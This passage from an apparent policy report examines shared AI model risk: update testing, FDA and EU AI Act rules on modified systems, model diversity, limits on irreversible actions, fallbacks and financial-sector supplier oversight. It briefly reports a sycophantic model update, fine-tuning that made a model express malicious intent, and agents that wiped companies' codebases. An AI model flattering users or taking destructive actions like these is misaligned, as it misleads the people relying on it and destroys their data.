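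Under the proposal, a new baseline requires at least 500 test runs for an agent in the top tier, 200 in the middle tier and 50 in the lowest, and people must review at least a tenth of the runs. The proposal's simulated institution has four, six and seven agents in these tiers, so a change that affects them all would require at least 3,550 runs and 355 reviews. At 15 minutes each, the reviews would take about 89 hours, or more than 1,000 hours a year if the model changes monthly. The top-tier agents also need attack tests. A bank whose agents can place trades could justify this work, but a small hospital might not have the staff.

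The interruption could be a greater burden than the testing. If all 17 agents use one model, the rule suspends them all at once, itself creating a common shock. If the institution pins the model version, it can test the new version while the old one keeps working, and would need to suspend agents only after a change it had not approved. Even then, suspension could do more harm than the update if there is no fallback.

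The proposal's simulation used artificial data and no language model. It examined how one agent's failure blocks the agents that depend on it and whether monitoring detects changed reasoning. It did not test whether suspension after an update prevents harm.

### Changes approved in advance

Regulators also have to decide which updates to review. Reviewing every update would delay improvements, but without any review, a product could effectively become a new one under its old approval. To address this, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets makers of medical devices that use AI get future changes approved in advance.

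The maker submits a predetermined change control plan with the device. According to the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the plan should describe the intended changes, explain how the maker will develop, test and introduce them, and assess their effects. Once the FDA authorises the device and its plan, the maker can introduce those changes without a new application for each one. The guidance also covers labelling and explains when a change still needs a new submission (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025).

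Such a plan suits changes that the maker controls. The maker of a stroke detector could plan to retrain it on scans from more hospitals and commit to a test that each version must pass. Planning for a provider's next foundation model would be harder, because the maker can't describe changes that the provider has not yet designed.

If a plan's test allowed each version to be half a percentage point less accurate than the last, ten permitted updates could lower accuracy by five points. Comparing every version with the one the FDA originally reviewed would prevent this.

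### Substantial modification under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act attaches its heaviest duties to high-risk systems. The triage tool would very likely be one, either because the Act lists emergency triage as a high-risk use or because the tool counts as a medical device. Its maker must carry out a conformity assessment, a documented check that the system meets the Act's requirements. The Act calls this maker the "provider", even if another company trained the model.

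*Article 43* of the EU AI Act (European Commission website) requires a new assessment after a substantial modification. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) defines a change as substantial if it was not foreseen or planned in the original assessment and it either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. *Recital 128* (European Commission website) gives a new operating system or software architecture as examples. For systems that keep learning during use, Article 43 explicitly exempts planned changes that the maker has documented.

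Makers therefore have a reason to describe future changes broadly in the first assessment. If a supplier of hiring software replaces the underlying model with a newer one, whether the change counts as substantial depends on what the first assessment anticipated. Schnurr asks for guidance on such cases, and the Commission was still preparing its guidelines in June 2026. A new assessment may also not be very independent, because for most of the listed uses, including hiring, the maker assesses its own system without an outside body.

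The rules also apply to one system at a time. Schnurr describes a hospital where one tool estimates a patient's risk before surgery and passes its score to other tools, including one that sets alarm thresholds on the ward. A planned update makes the score more accurate for elderly patients, so it is probably not a substantial modification. But the ward tool's makers validated it on the old scores, so its alarms may now work less well even though nobody has changed it.

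A small live trial may itself raise legal questions. The Act exempts research and testing before a product's release, but not testing in real-world conditions, for which high-risk systems have a separate, regulated route. Schnurr finds it unclear how the exemption applies when a provider tests an updated general-purpose model on some of its users.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed all the high-risk duties to December 2027 for listed uses and August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. High-risk systems already on the market by then are exempt until their design changes significantly. The exemption spares makers from reassessing all their old products at once, but it also gives them a reason to delay a safety improvement that would end it. Even exempt systems must comply by August 2030 if they are intended for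 public authorities.

### When a modifier becomes responsible

Under *Article 25* of the EU AI Act, on the European Commission's website, a hospital takes on a maker's legal duties if it substantially modifies a high-risk system or gives another system a new purpose that makes it high-risk. For example, a hospital that instructed a general-purpose chatbot to sort emergency patients could take on these duties even if it didn't change the model's weights.

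The original maker must then supply technical documents, disclose known limitations and give access for testing, unless it clearly stated that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. A hospital that ignores such a warning could bear the full duties with little help.

A different test determines who is responsible for a modified general-purpose model. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that fine-tunes a model becomes its provider only if the fine-tuning uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. Even then, its duties cover only the modification. If the company can't find out or estimate the original amount, the threshold is a third of 10²³ operations for most general-purpose models and a third of 10²⁵ for those with systemic risk, according to the law firm Freshfields. These thresholds come from guidelines that are not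 legally binding.

Hospital fine-tuning is unlikely to come close to either threshold. A common estimate of training computation is six times the number of weights times the number of word fragments in the training text. Fine-tuning a model with 32 billion weights on 10 million fragments would therefore take about 2 × 10¹⁸ operations, roughly 1/17,000 of the lower threshold. The rule spares small developers a lot of paperwork, but computation is a poor measure of how much behaviour has changed. In OpenAI's experiments, 6,000 bad examples were enough to make a model express malicious intent.

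| EU duties | Apply from | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Providers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2025; fines possible from 2 August 2026 | European Commission |
| General-purpose models on the market before August 2025 | 2 August 2027 | European Commission |
| High-risk uses listed in the Act, such as hiring | 2 December 2027 | European Union |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 | European Union |
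| Older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 | European Union |

### Testing slowly and patching quickly

All these controls take time, but now that AI finds software flaws so quickly, security patches often can't wait.

Official advice in 2026 has stressed speed. In *Preparing for a ‘vulnerability patch wave’*, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) urged organisations to prepare now for a wave of patches that will address decades of accumulated weaknesses. In June the US government cut a federal deadline for patching to three days, which is too short for a two-week trial. Rosanes (2026), in *US cuts cyber patch window to three days as AI threats rise*, writes that insurers may use the deadline as a benchmark even though it does not bind them.

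How long to test an update depends on the danger of waiting. Suppose an untested patch has a 2% chance of breaking a service. One day of testing lowers this to 0.5%, and ten more days lower it to 0.2%. Each day of delay carries a 1% chance of an attack that would do as much damage as a broken service. The first day of testing is worthwhile because it removes 1.5 percentage points of risk and adds one. The next ten days remove only 0.3 points and add almost ten. If an attack would do ten times as much damage, even the first day of testing would increase the expected damage.

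A deployer can sometimes gain more time for testing by making the flaw harder to exploit. If disconnecting the affected server from the internet cut the daily chance of attack to 0.02%, ten more days of testing would add only 0.2 percentage points of risk and would be worthwhile in the original example. Dick O'Brien of the security company Symantec argues for a shift towards such measures, as Coker (2026) reports in *Security Teams Must Shift from Patching to Mitigation in the AI Era*. O'Brien thinks the time available for patching is shrinking so fast that organisations should plan for attackers to exploit their flaws.

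Handling security patches separately from model updates also helps. A patch to the serving software can go through a short automated test and a staged release over a few hours, with the full test afterwards. A new model version can go through the full test before release, unless it fixes a dangerous vulnerability. Deployers whose systems automatically fetched the newest version were the most exposed to the malicious LiteLLM releases, so installing every update automatically is risky, even though it is faster.

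European product rules leave some room for quick repairs. According to Schnurr, EU guidance on these rules allows makers to treat software updates as maintenance if they don't affect compliance. The Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for digital products, has its own test for substantial modification. Under the draft guidance, the test was whether an update introduces new or greater risks. The European Commission published the final guidance, with 67 practical examples, in July 2026 (*Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation*). The law's main duties apply from 11 December 2027.

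### Changes that nobody announces

A gate works only if the deployer can keep the old version running until the new one passes, but after a silent update the new version is already making decisions. *Test Before You Deploy* acknowledges that a deployer may also struggle to tell whether new weights, a changed filter or chance caused a shift in behaviour. The system that Narayanan and Nagaraj propose detects changes by regularly querying the provider's API for the current version, so it would miss an update that kept the same version name.

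Daily tests can shorten the delay in noticing a silent update. Suppose a hospital runs 300 stored cases every night and normally sees about six answers change by chance. A silent update that changed another 5% of answers would raise the number to about 21, which staff should notice the next morning. An update that changed another 0.5% would raise it to between seven and eight, too small a rise to stand out. In either case, the hospital would already have been using the new version in patients' care.

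Providers' promises give deployers only partial control over model updates. A dated model version stays available only until the provider retires it, and Abraham and Bucknall found no provider that lets outsiders verify which model is answering. After a GPT-4o update proved sycophantic, OpenAI promised to block launches over behaviour problems. That promise commits OpenAI to improving its own tests, but does not give deployers time to run theirs.

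EU law requires providers of most general-purpose models to give up-to-date documentation to companies that build on them, though accurate documentation can still arrive after an update. Article 25 will require a written agreement between the maker of a high-risk system and the supplier of its model, covering the information and technical access the maker needs to comply. The article does not set a notice period for updates, so the maker has to negotiate one. If testing, a trial and approval each take two weeks, the maker needs at least six weeks' notice, with the old version available throughout. If the contract guaranteed only 30 days, the maker would have to choose between an update it had not finished assessing and its fallback.

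## How shared exposure is reduced

Careful checks on updates make a shared fault less likely, but some faults will still get through. Deployers can limit the damage by using different models, separating their systems, restricting the irreversible actions a model can take, and practising how to work without it.

### What a second model adds

Suppose a triage model decides only whether a patient is urgent, and misjudges 4% of patients. The hospital adds an equally accurate model from another company, and a nurse decides whenever the two disagree. If the models' errors are independent, both models misjudge 0.16% of patients (0.04 × 0.04). If the second model instead misjudges half of the patients the first one misjudges, both misjudge 2%. The nurse never examines those patients, because the models agree about them. Even a nurse who settles every disagreement correctly would then remove only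 half of the first model's errors, compared with 96% if the errors were independent.

| Second model | Both models wrong | Models disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong on 4%, independently of the first | 0.16% | 7.68% |
| Wrong on 4%, including half of the first model's errors | 2% | 4% |
| Wrong on 6%, including a quarter of the first model's errors | 1% | 8% |

When two models are equally accurate, the nurse examines two disagreements to catch one of the first model's errors, however much the two models' errors overlap. But the more they overlap, the fewer errors the nurse can catch.

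The model that is wrong on 6% is a better check than the one that is wrong on 4%, whose errors overlap with the first model's, though it doubles the nurse's work and would be a worse replacement if the first model became unavailable. If the hospital chose on accuracy alone, it would pick the wrong model. Choosing this way may even make overlap more likely, since Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models agree more on their wrong answers. That study compared answers to benchmark questions, so it doesn't show how much a working hospital would gain from a second model.

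A second model can also limit how many hospitals fail together. Suppose a model has a 1% chance each year of a fault that makes all its users fail. If 200 hospitals share one model, all 200 fail in 1% of years. If half of them use another model with the same risk and independent faults, some hospitals fail in about 2% of years, but all 200 fail in only 0.01%. The average is still two hospital failures a year, but the average in the worst 1% of years (the expected shortfall) falls from 200 to about 101. If half of each model's faults coincide with the other's, the expected shortfall falls only to 150.

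Using more suppliers also means more updates. If each model gets 24 updates a year and each update has a 2% chance of a serious fault, a hospital that uses two models has a 62% chance of at least one serious fault in a year, compared with 38% for a hospital that uses one. If its staff have time for only 24 full tests a year, half of the two models' updates are installed without a full test.

Two models can still stop working at the same time if they run on the same cloud. Clearing houses, which stand between buyers and sellers in financial markets and settle their trades, already face pressure to use more than one cloud supplier. *EU clearing houses pressured to diversify cloud vendors* (Alexander, 2026) reports that risk officers and regulators see concentration among technology suppliers as a barrier to resilience.

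### Separating systems

Separation reduces the number of systems a fault can reach. In the earlier contagion example with a branching ratio of 1.2, removing one of each system's four connections lowers the ratio to 0.9. In a network of 1,000 systems, a fault then reaches at most ten systems on average, instead of about 100.

The most detailed official advice concerns operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment such as pumps and turbines. Nine security agencies from seven countries, including the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), published it in December 2025 as *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. The agencies prefer that the plant send data out to the AI system without giving the system a standing connection back in.

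A water company could, for example, export pump readings to a model on its office network that predicts which pump will need repair. If an update makes the predictions useless, the company wastes some maintenance visits, but the model cannot stop a pump. This fits how plants tend to use AI. According to CISA, models close to the machinery are mostly small predictive ones, while language models typically serve the business side, sometimes with data exported from the plant.

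Separation makes the water company somewhat slower to act, because a model without a connection to the pumps can't respond to a sudden drop in pressure. Someone also has to maintain the transfer equipment and act on the recommendations. Engineers can still cause a fault in the pumps by following bad advice from the model. Separation also doesn't protect against a common shock. If 50 unconnected water companies use the same model, they all receive a faulty update directly from the provider.

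### Limiting irreversible actions

Nagaraj and Lee argue that only prevention lowers the minimum loss from irreversible harm, which is a reason to prevent a model from taking some actions at all. But an operator can often allow an action and make it temporarily reversible. Suppose an agent starts deleting 1,000 wrong records a day and staff notice after three days. If each deletion is permanent immediately, the organisation loses 3,000 records. With a two-day hold before deletions become final, it loses 1,000, and with a hold of three days or more it loses none.

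RAND cites reports of such errors, in which agents wiped companies' codebases. It also cites a survey by the consultancy Deloitte in which only one in five firms said it had a mature way of governing autonomous agents. The survey focused on firms already expanding their use of AI, so less experienced firms are probably no better prepared.

A hold does not help once a dose of medicine has been given or a floodgate opened. For physical systems, the nine agencies advise operators to limit AI's active control unless a person is involved, because a problem can escalate before anyone notices it. They write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) also argues for limiting AI's autonomy in critical infrastructure, because AI built to handle statistically predictable uncertainty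 copes badly with cascading failures, which fall outside its training assumptions. This is an argument about design rather than an experimental result, but it identifies a weakness in approving models by track record, since a good record in normal conditions is little evidence of how a model will perform in a crisis.

These limits can lead to deaths as well as add expense. If a nurse must approve every urgent referral, a stroke patient may have to wait because the nurse is busy. Such limits are easiest to justify when the action is rare, a mistake would do permanent damage and a few minutes' delay does little harm.

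### Fallbacks that staff practise

CISA recommends that every AI-enabled process be able to revert to conventional automation or manual control, with set thresholds for when to do so. Operators should add AI failures to their emergency plans, including how to bypass or replace the system. When buying equipment, they should negotiate the right to switch off its AI features and ask whether it can run without a continuous connection to the supplier. A plant could have kept such equipment running when two hosted models became unavailable in June 2026.

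Practicing without the tool can increase errors overall. In the earlier example, nurses who are out of practice misjudge 30% of patients during the 1% of the time when the tool is down, and 10.2% overall. Suppose the nurses work without the tool for another 5% of patients, and this keeps their own error rate at 20%. They make fewer errors during an outage, but the overall error rate rises to 10.6% because the practice sessions cause more errors than they prevent. The practice could still be worthwhile if an outage would hit every hospital in the region at once.

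The hospital could avoid most of this downside by having nurses record their own rating before they see the tool's. If that preserved their skill equally well, the overall rate would fall to 10.1%, though each patient would take a little longer. The nine agencies similarly say that involving people in decisions also maintains the training they need in an emergency. How much practice a skill needs is uncertain, and the two colonoscopy studies differ on whether doctors lose skill at all.

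### Infrastructure that runs on AI, and AI that runs on infrastructure

In some sectors, the fallback has to work during the same emergency that disables the model. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, examines this problem in the United States. AI is becoming essential to managing the energy grid, transport and communications, but it also depends on data centres, power, water and telecommunications.

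A blackout could last longer if the AI model helping to restore power depends on the same power supply. Suppose a model helps engineers restore a region's power in 36 hours instead of 72, but runs in a data centre in that region with backup fuel for 24 hours. When the fuel runs out, the model stops with two-thirds of the work finished. The engineers need another 24 hours to do the rest by the old method, so the blackout lasts 48 hours, or longer if they no longer know that method. Running the model in another region would keep it available, provided that the communications lines survived.

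Pendleton and colleagues expect AI to displace workers gradually, increasing reliance on it and leaving people fewer chances to intervene or reverse course. They compare the present with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet, and write that utilities have struggled with cyber threats ever since. They think the stakes are higher now. A failed model at a bank might cause an unnecessary fraud alert, they write, whereas one that controls a utility could cut off power or water. The contrast is fair for a single failure, but it understates the harm that a failure shared by many banks could do. If every large bank's fraud filter blocked legitimate payments on the same day, people would have trouble buying food.

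The paper applies established practices for adopting risky technology to AI in infrastructure. It urges all branches of the federal and state governments, as well as businesses and non-governmental bodies, to act on its recommendations now, before changes become too difficult or expensive. It also argues that the current boom in AI construction can bear the cost of resilience measures. All these groups need to act because none can do the work alone. For example, only a water company can practise running its pumps by hand, but it can't see how many other water companies use the same model, which a government could find out.

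Kolasky's earlier article, *From Code to Concrete*, covered the technical part of such work, calling for mapping, hardening and stress-testing the systems that make AI possible so that one component's failure does not spread. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wants the government to designate the AI sector as critical infrastructure, with CISA in charge of its cybersecurity. According to SC Media's *Report calls for AI sector to be designated critical infrastructure* (2026), this would unlock federal resources, but choosing a lead agency could be difficult because the Commerce and Treasury departments already have large roles in AI policy. In November, OT Cyber Coalition's *The Missing Pillar of AI Security* made 18 recommendations to Congress and the administration after roundtables with nearly 70 participants. They include strengthening basic cybersecurity and using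 AI to defend industrial equipment, though using AI this way would add to the dependence that Pendleton and colleagues describe.

### Oversight of shared suppliers

Finance has gone further than other sectors in supervising suppliers that many firms rely on. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since January 2025. It sets rules for how financial firms manage technology risk and lets the three European supervisory authorities (for banking, insurance and securities markets) designate suppliers as critical.

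To choose them, the authorities began with registers in which financial firms record their contracts for technology services, according to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025). The registers are a large-scale version of the dependency maps described earlier, and they can miss the same indirect dependencies, such as when a bank uses a foundation model through another company's software and has no contract with the model's developer.

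The authorities published a list of 19 suppliers on 18 November 2025. It covers large cloud companies, data centres, network providers and makers of specialist financial technology, according to Morgan Lewis' *DORA* (2025). OpenAI and Anthropic are not on the list. At a conference in Paris on 2 December 2026, officials indicated that dedicated AI developers were likely to meet the criteria in future but gave no timetable. Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026) reports that some AI companies have expressed interest in joining the framework, which might reassure their customers.

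Under DORA, the overseer can demand information, inspect a supplier and issue recommendations, with financial penalties in certain circumstances. Clancy and Pielichata (2026), in *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list*, report that the list includes some suppliers' EU subsidiaries, but that regulators' control over cloud providers could still be limited. Outside suppliers caused about a third of technology failures in DORA's first annual report, according to Walker (2026), in *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows*. That figure doesn't show how many firms each failure affected, so it doesn't establish how much of the joint risk comes from suppliers.

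In the United Kingdom, the Treasury can designate a company a "critical third party" if its failure could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it (Compare the Cloud, *The Bank of England Now Oversees Your Cloud Provider*). The rules took effect on 1 January 2025 but bind only designated companies (Morrison Foerster, *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties*), and there were none for the first 18 months. In April 2026, Meg Hillier, chair of Parliament's Treasury Committee, complained that the powers were "sitting unused while we remain vulnerable" (Bruce, 2026, *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system*).

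The first four designations took effect on 13 July 2026. They cover units of Microsoft, Google Cloud, Amazon Web Services and Oracle, according to the UK government's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*. None of the four is a specialist AI developer, though the Treasury can add more companies at any time. Regulators can gather information, assess resilience, and make and enforce rules, but only for the systemic services that these companies provide to the financial sector.

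Both regimes aim to make existing suppliers less likely to fail and quicker to recover, but neither requires banks to spread their business among more suppliers. Each financial firm remains responsible for its own arrangements. The regimes also cover only services to the financial sector. If a model fails at 30 banks and 200 hospitals at once, financial regulators have powers over the service to the banks but not the service to the hospitals.

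### What the EU AI Act means by systemic risk

The AI Act applies across sectors, but it addresses systemic risk through the model rather than through the services that depend on it. Article 3 defines systemic risk as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. The risk must also be able to spread widely along the supply chain and have a significant effect on the EU market, either through the models' reach or through harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society.

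High-impact capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Under Article 51, a model is presumed to have them if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold, based on criteria in an annex to the Act such as the model's size, benchmark results and number of users. A model with at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU counts as having a high impact because of its reach. Providers of designated models must evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity.

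A model can be vital to a service and still meet neither numerical test. Training a model with 32 billion weights on 15 trillion word fragments takes about 2.9 × 10²⁴ operations, by the common estimate of six operations per weight per fragment. That is less than a third of the threshold. If 200 hospitals used the model for triage, they would make up 2% of the 10,000 business users that the reach test requires. If they downloaded the weights, the provider might have no registered users to count. The Commission could still use its other criteria, but it would have to identify the model without the help of either test.

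For a model that does qualify, the Act can reduce the chance of a common shock. A provider that has to assess risks across the EU has reason to release updates in stages, and incident reports could reveal that failures in several countries had the same cause. The Act is much weaker against errors that different models share. If regulators allowed triage models an error rate of 5%, two models that were each wrong on 4% of patients would both pass, whether they were wrong on the same 0.16% of patients or the same 2%. Someone would have to test the models together to measure that overlap. Hacker and colleagues criticise the definition for covering only risks specific to the most advanced models, and their criticism applies here too, because ordinary models can also have overlapping errors.

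### Would forced diversity do more harm than good?

Shared models are often popular because they are good, so moving people off them can cause more harm than it prevents. Suppose 200 hospitals each see 200 patients a day, and a regulator moves half of the hospitals from a model that rates 4% of patients wrongly to one that rates 6% wrongly. That adds 146,000 wrong ratings a year, before nurses correct any.

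In return, the hospitals become less likely to fail together. This example assumes that each model has a 1% chance a year of a one-day fault that makes half its ratings wrong. With one shared model, the fault causes 20,000 errors, or 200 a year on average. Splitting the hospitals between two models leaves that average unchanged, because faults happen twice as often but each causes half as many errors. If errors do no more harm than usual when half the hospitals fail, each error in a failure of all 200 would have to do more than 700 times the usual harm to outweigh the second model's lower accuracy. If the second model were only 0.01 percentage points less accurate, about five times the usual harm would be enough.

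Most of this objection disappears if hospitals use the better model every day and keep the other as a standby, because they give up accuracy only while the main model is out of service. However, the standby's provider must have spare capacity, and the standby helps only after someone notices that the main model has gone wrong.

Restrictions can also delay improvements in safety. If a rule had kept Waymo's fleet small in case a shared fault hit every car, the fleet would have prevented fewer injury crashes, judging by the reduction the company reports. This is a good argument against capping the use of a safer system. It is a weak argument against requiring a fallback, because a car that can pull over safely when its software fails still prevents just as many crashes the rest of the time.

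Diversity is also hard to enforce. A hospital could comply with a two-supplier rule by buying two products built on the same foundation model. Requiring different foundation models would not guarantee different errors, and a regulator would need the joint tests that hardly anyone now runs to require independence.

When deployers choose for themselves, a hospital that picks the most accurate model doesn't bear the harm to neighbouring hospitals' patients if they all fail together. Its incentive resembles that of the firms in Kleinberg and Raghavan's hiring model. Better information would not remove that incentive, so there is a case for public money or rules, at least where a joint failure would endanger lives.

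The remaining dispute is about timing. The Bank of England said in April that firms had not yet adopted advanced AI in ways that posed a systemic risk, and early rules may target the wrong thing, as thresholds based on training computation may turn out to. Pendleton and colleagues reply that waiting makes the remedies more expensive, because organisations will have rebuilt their operations around AI. This argument is most convincing for manual skills and backup equipment, which take years to replace. It is less convincing for compulsory second models, since a hospital can add a supplier later if a joint test shows that the new model makes different mistakes.
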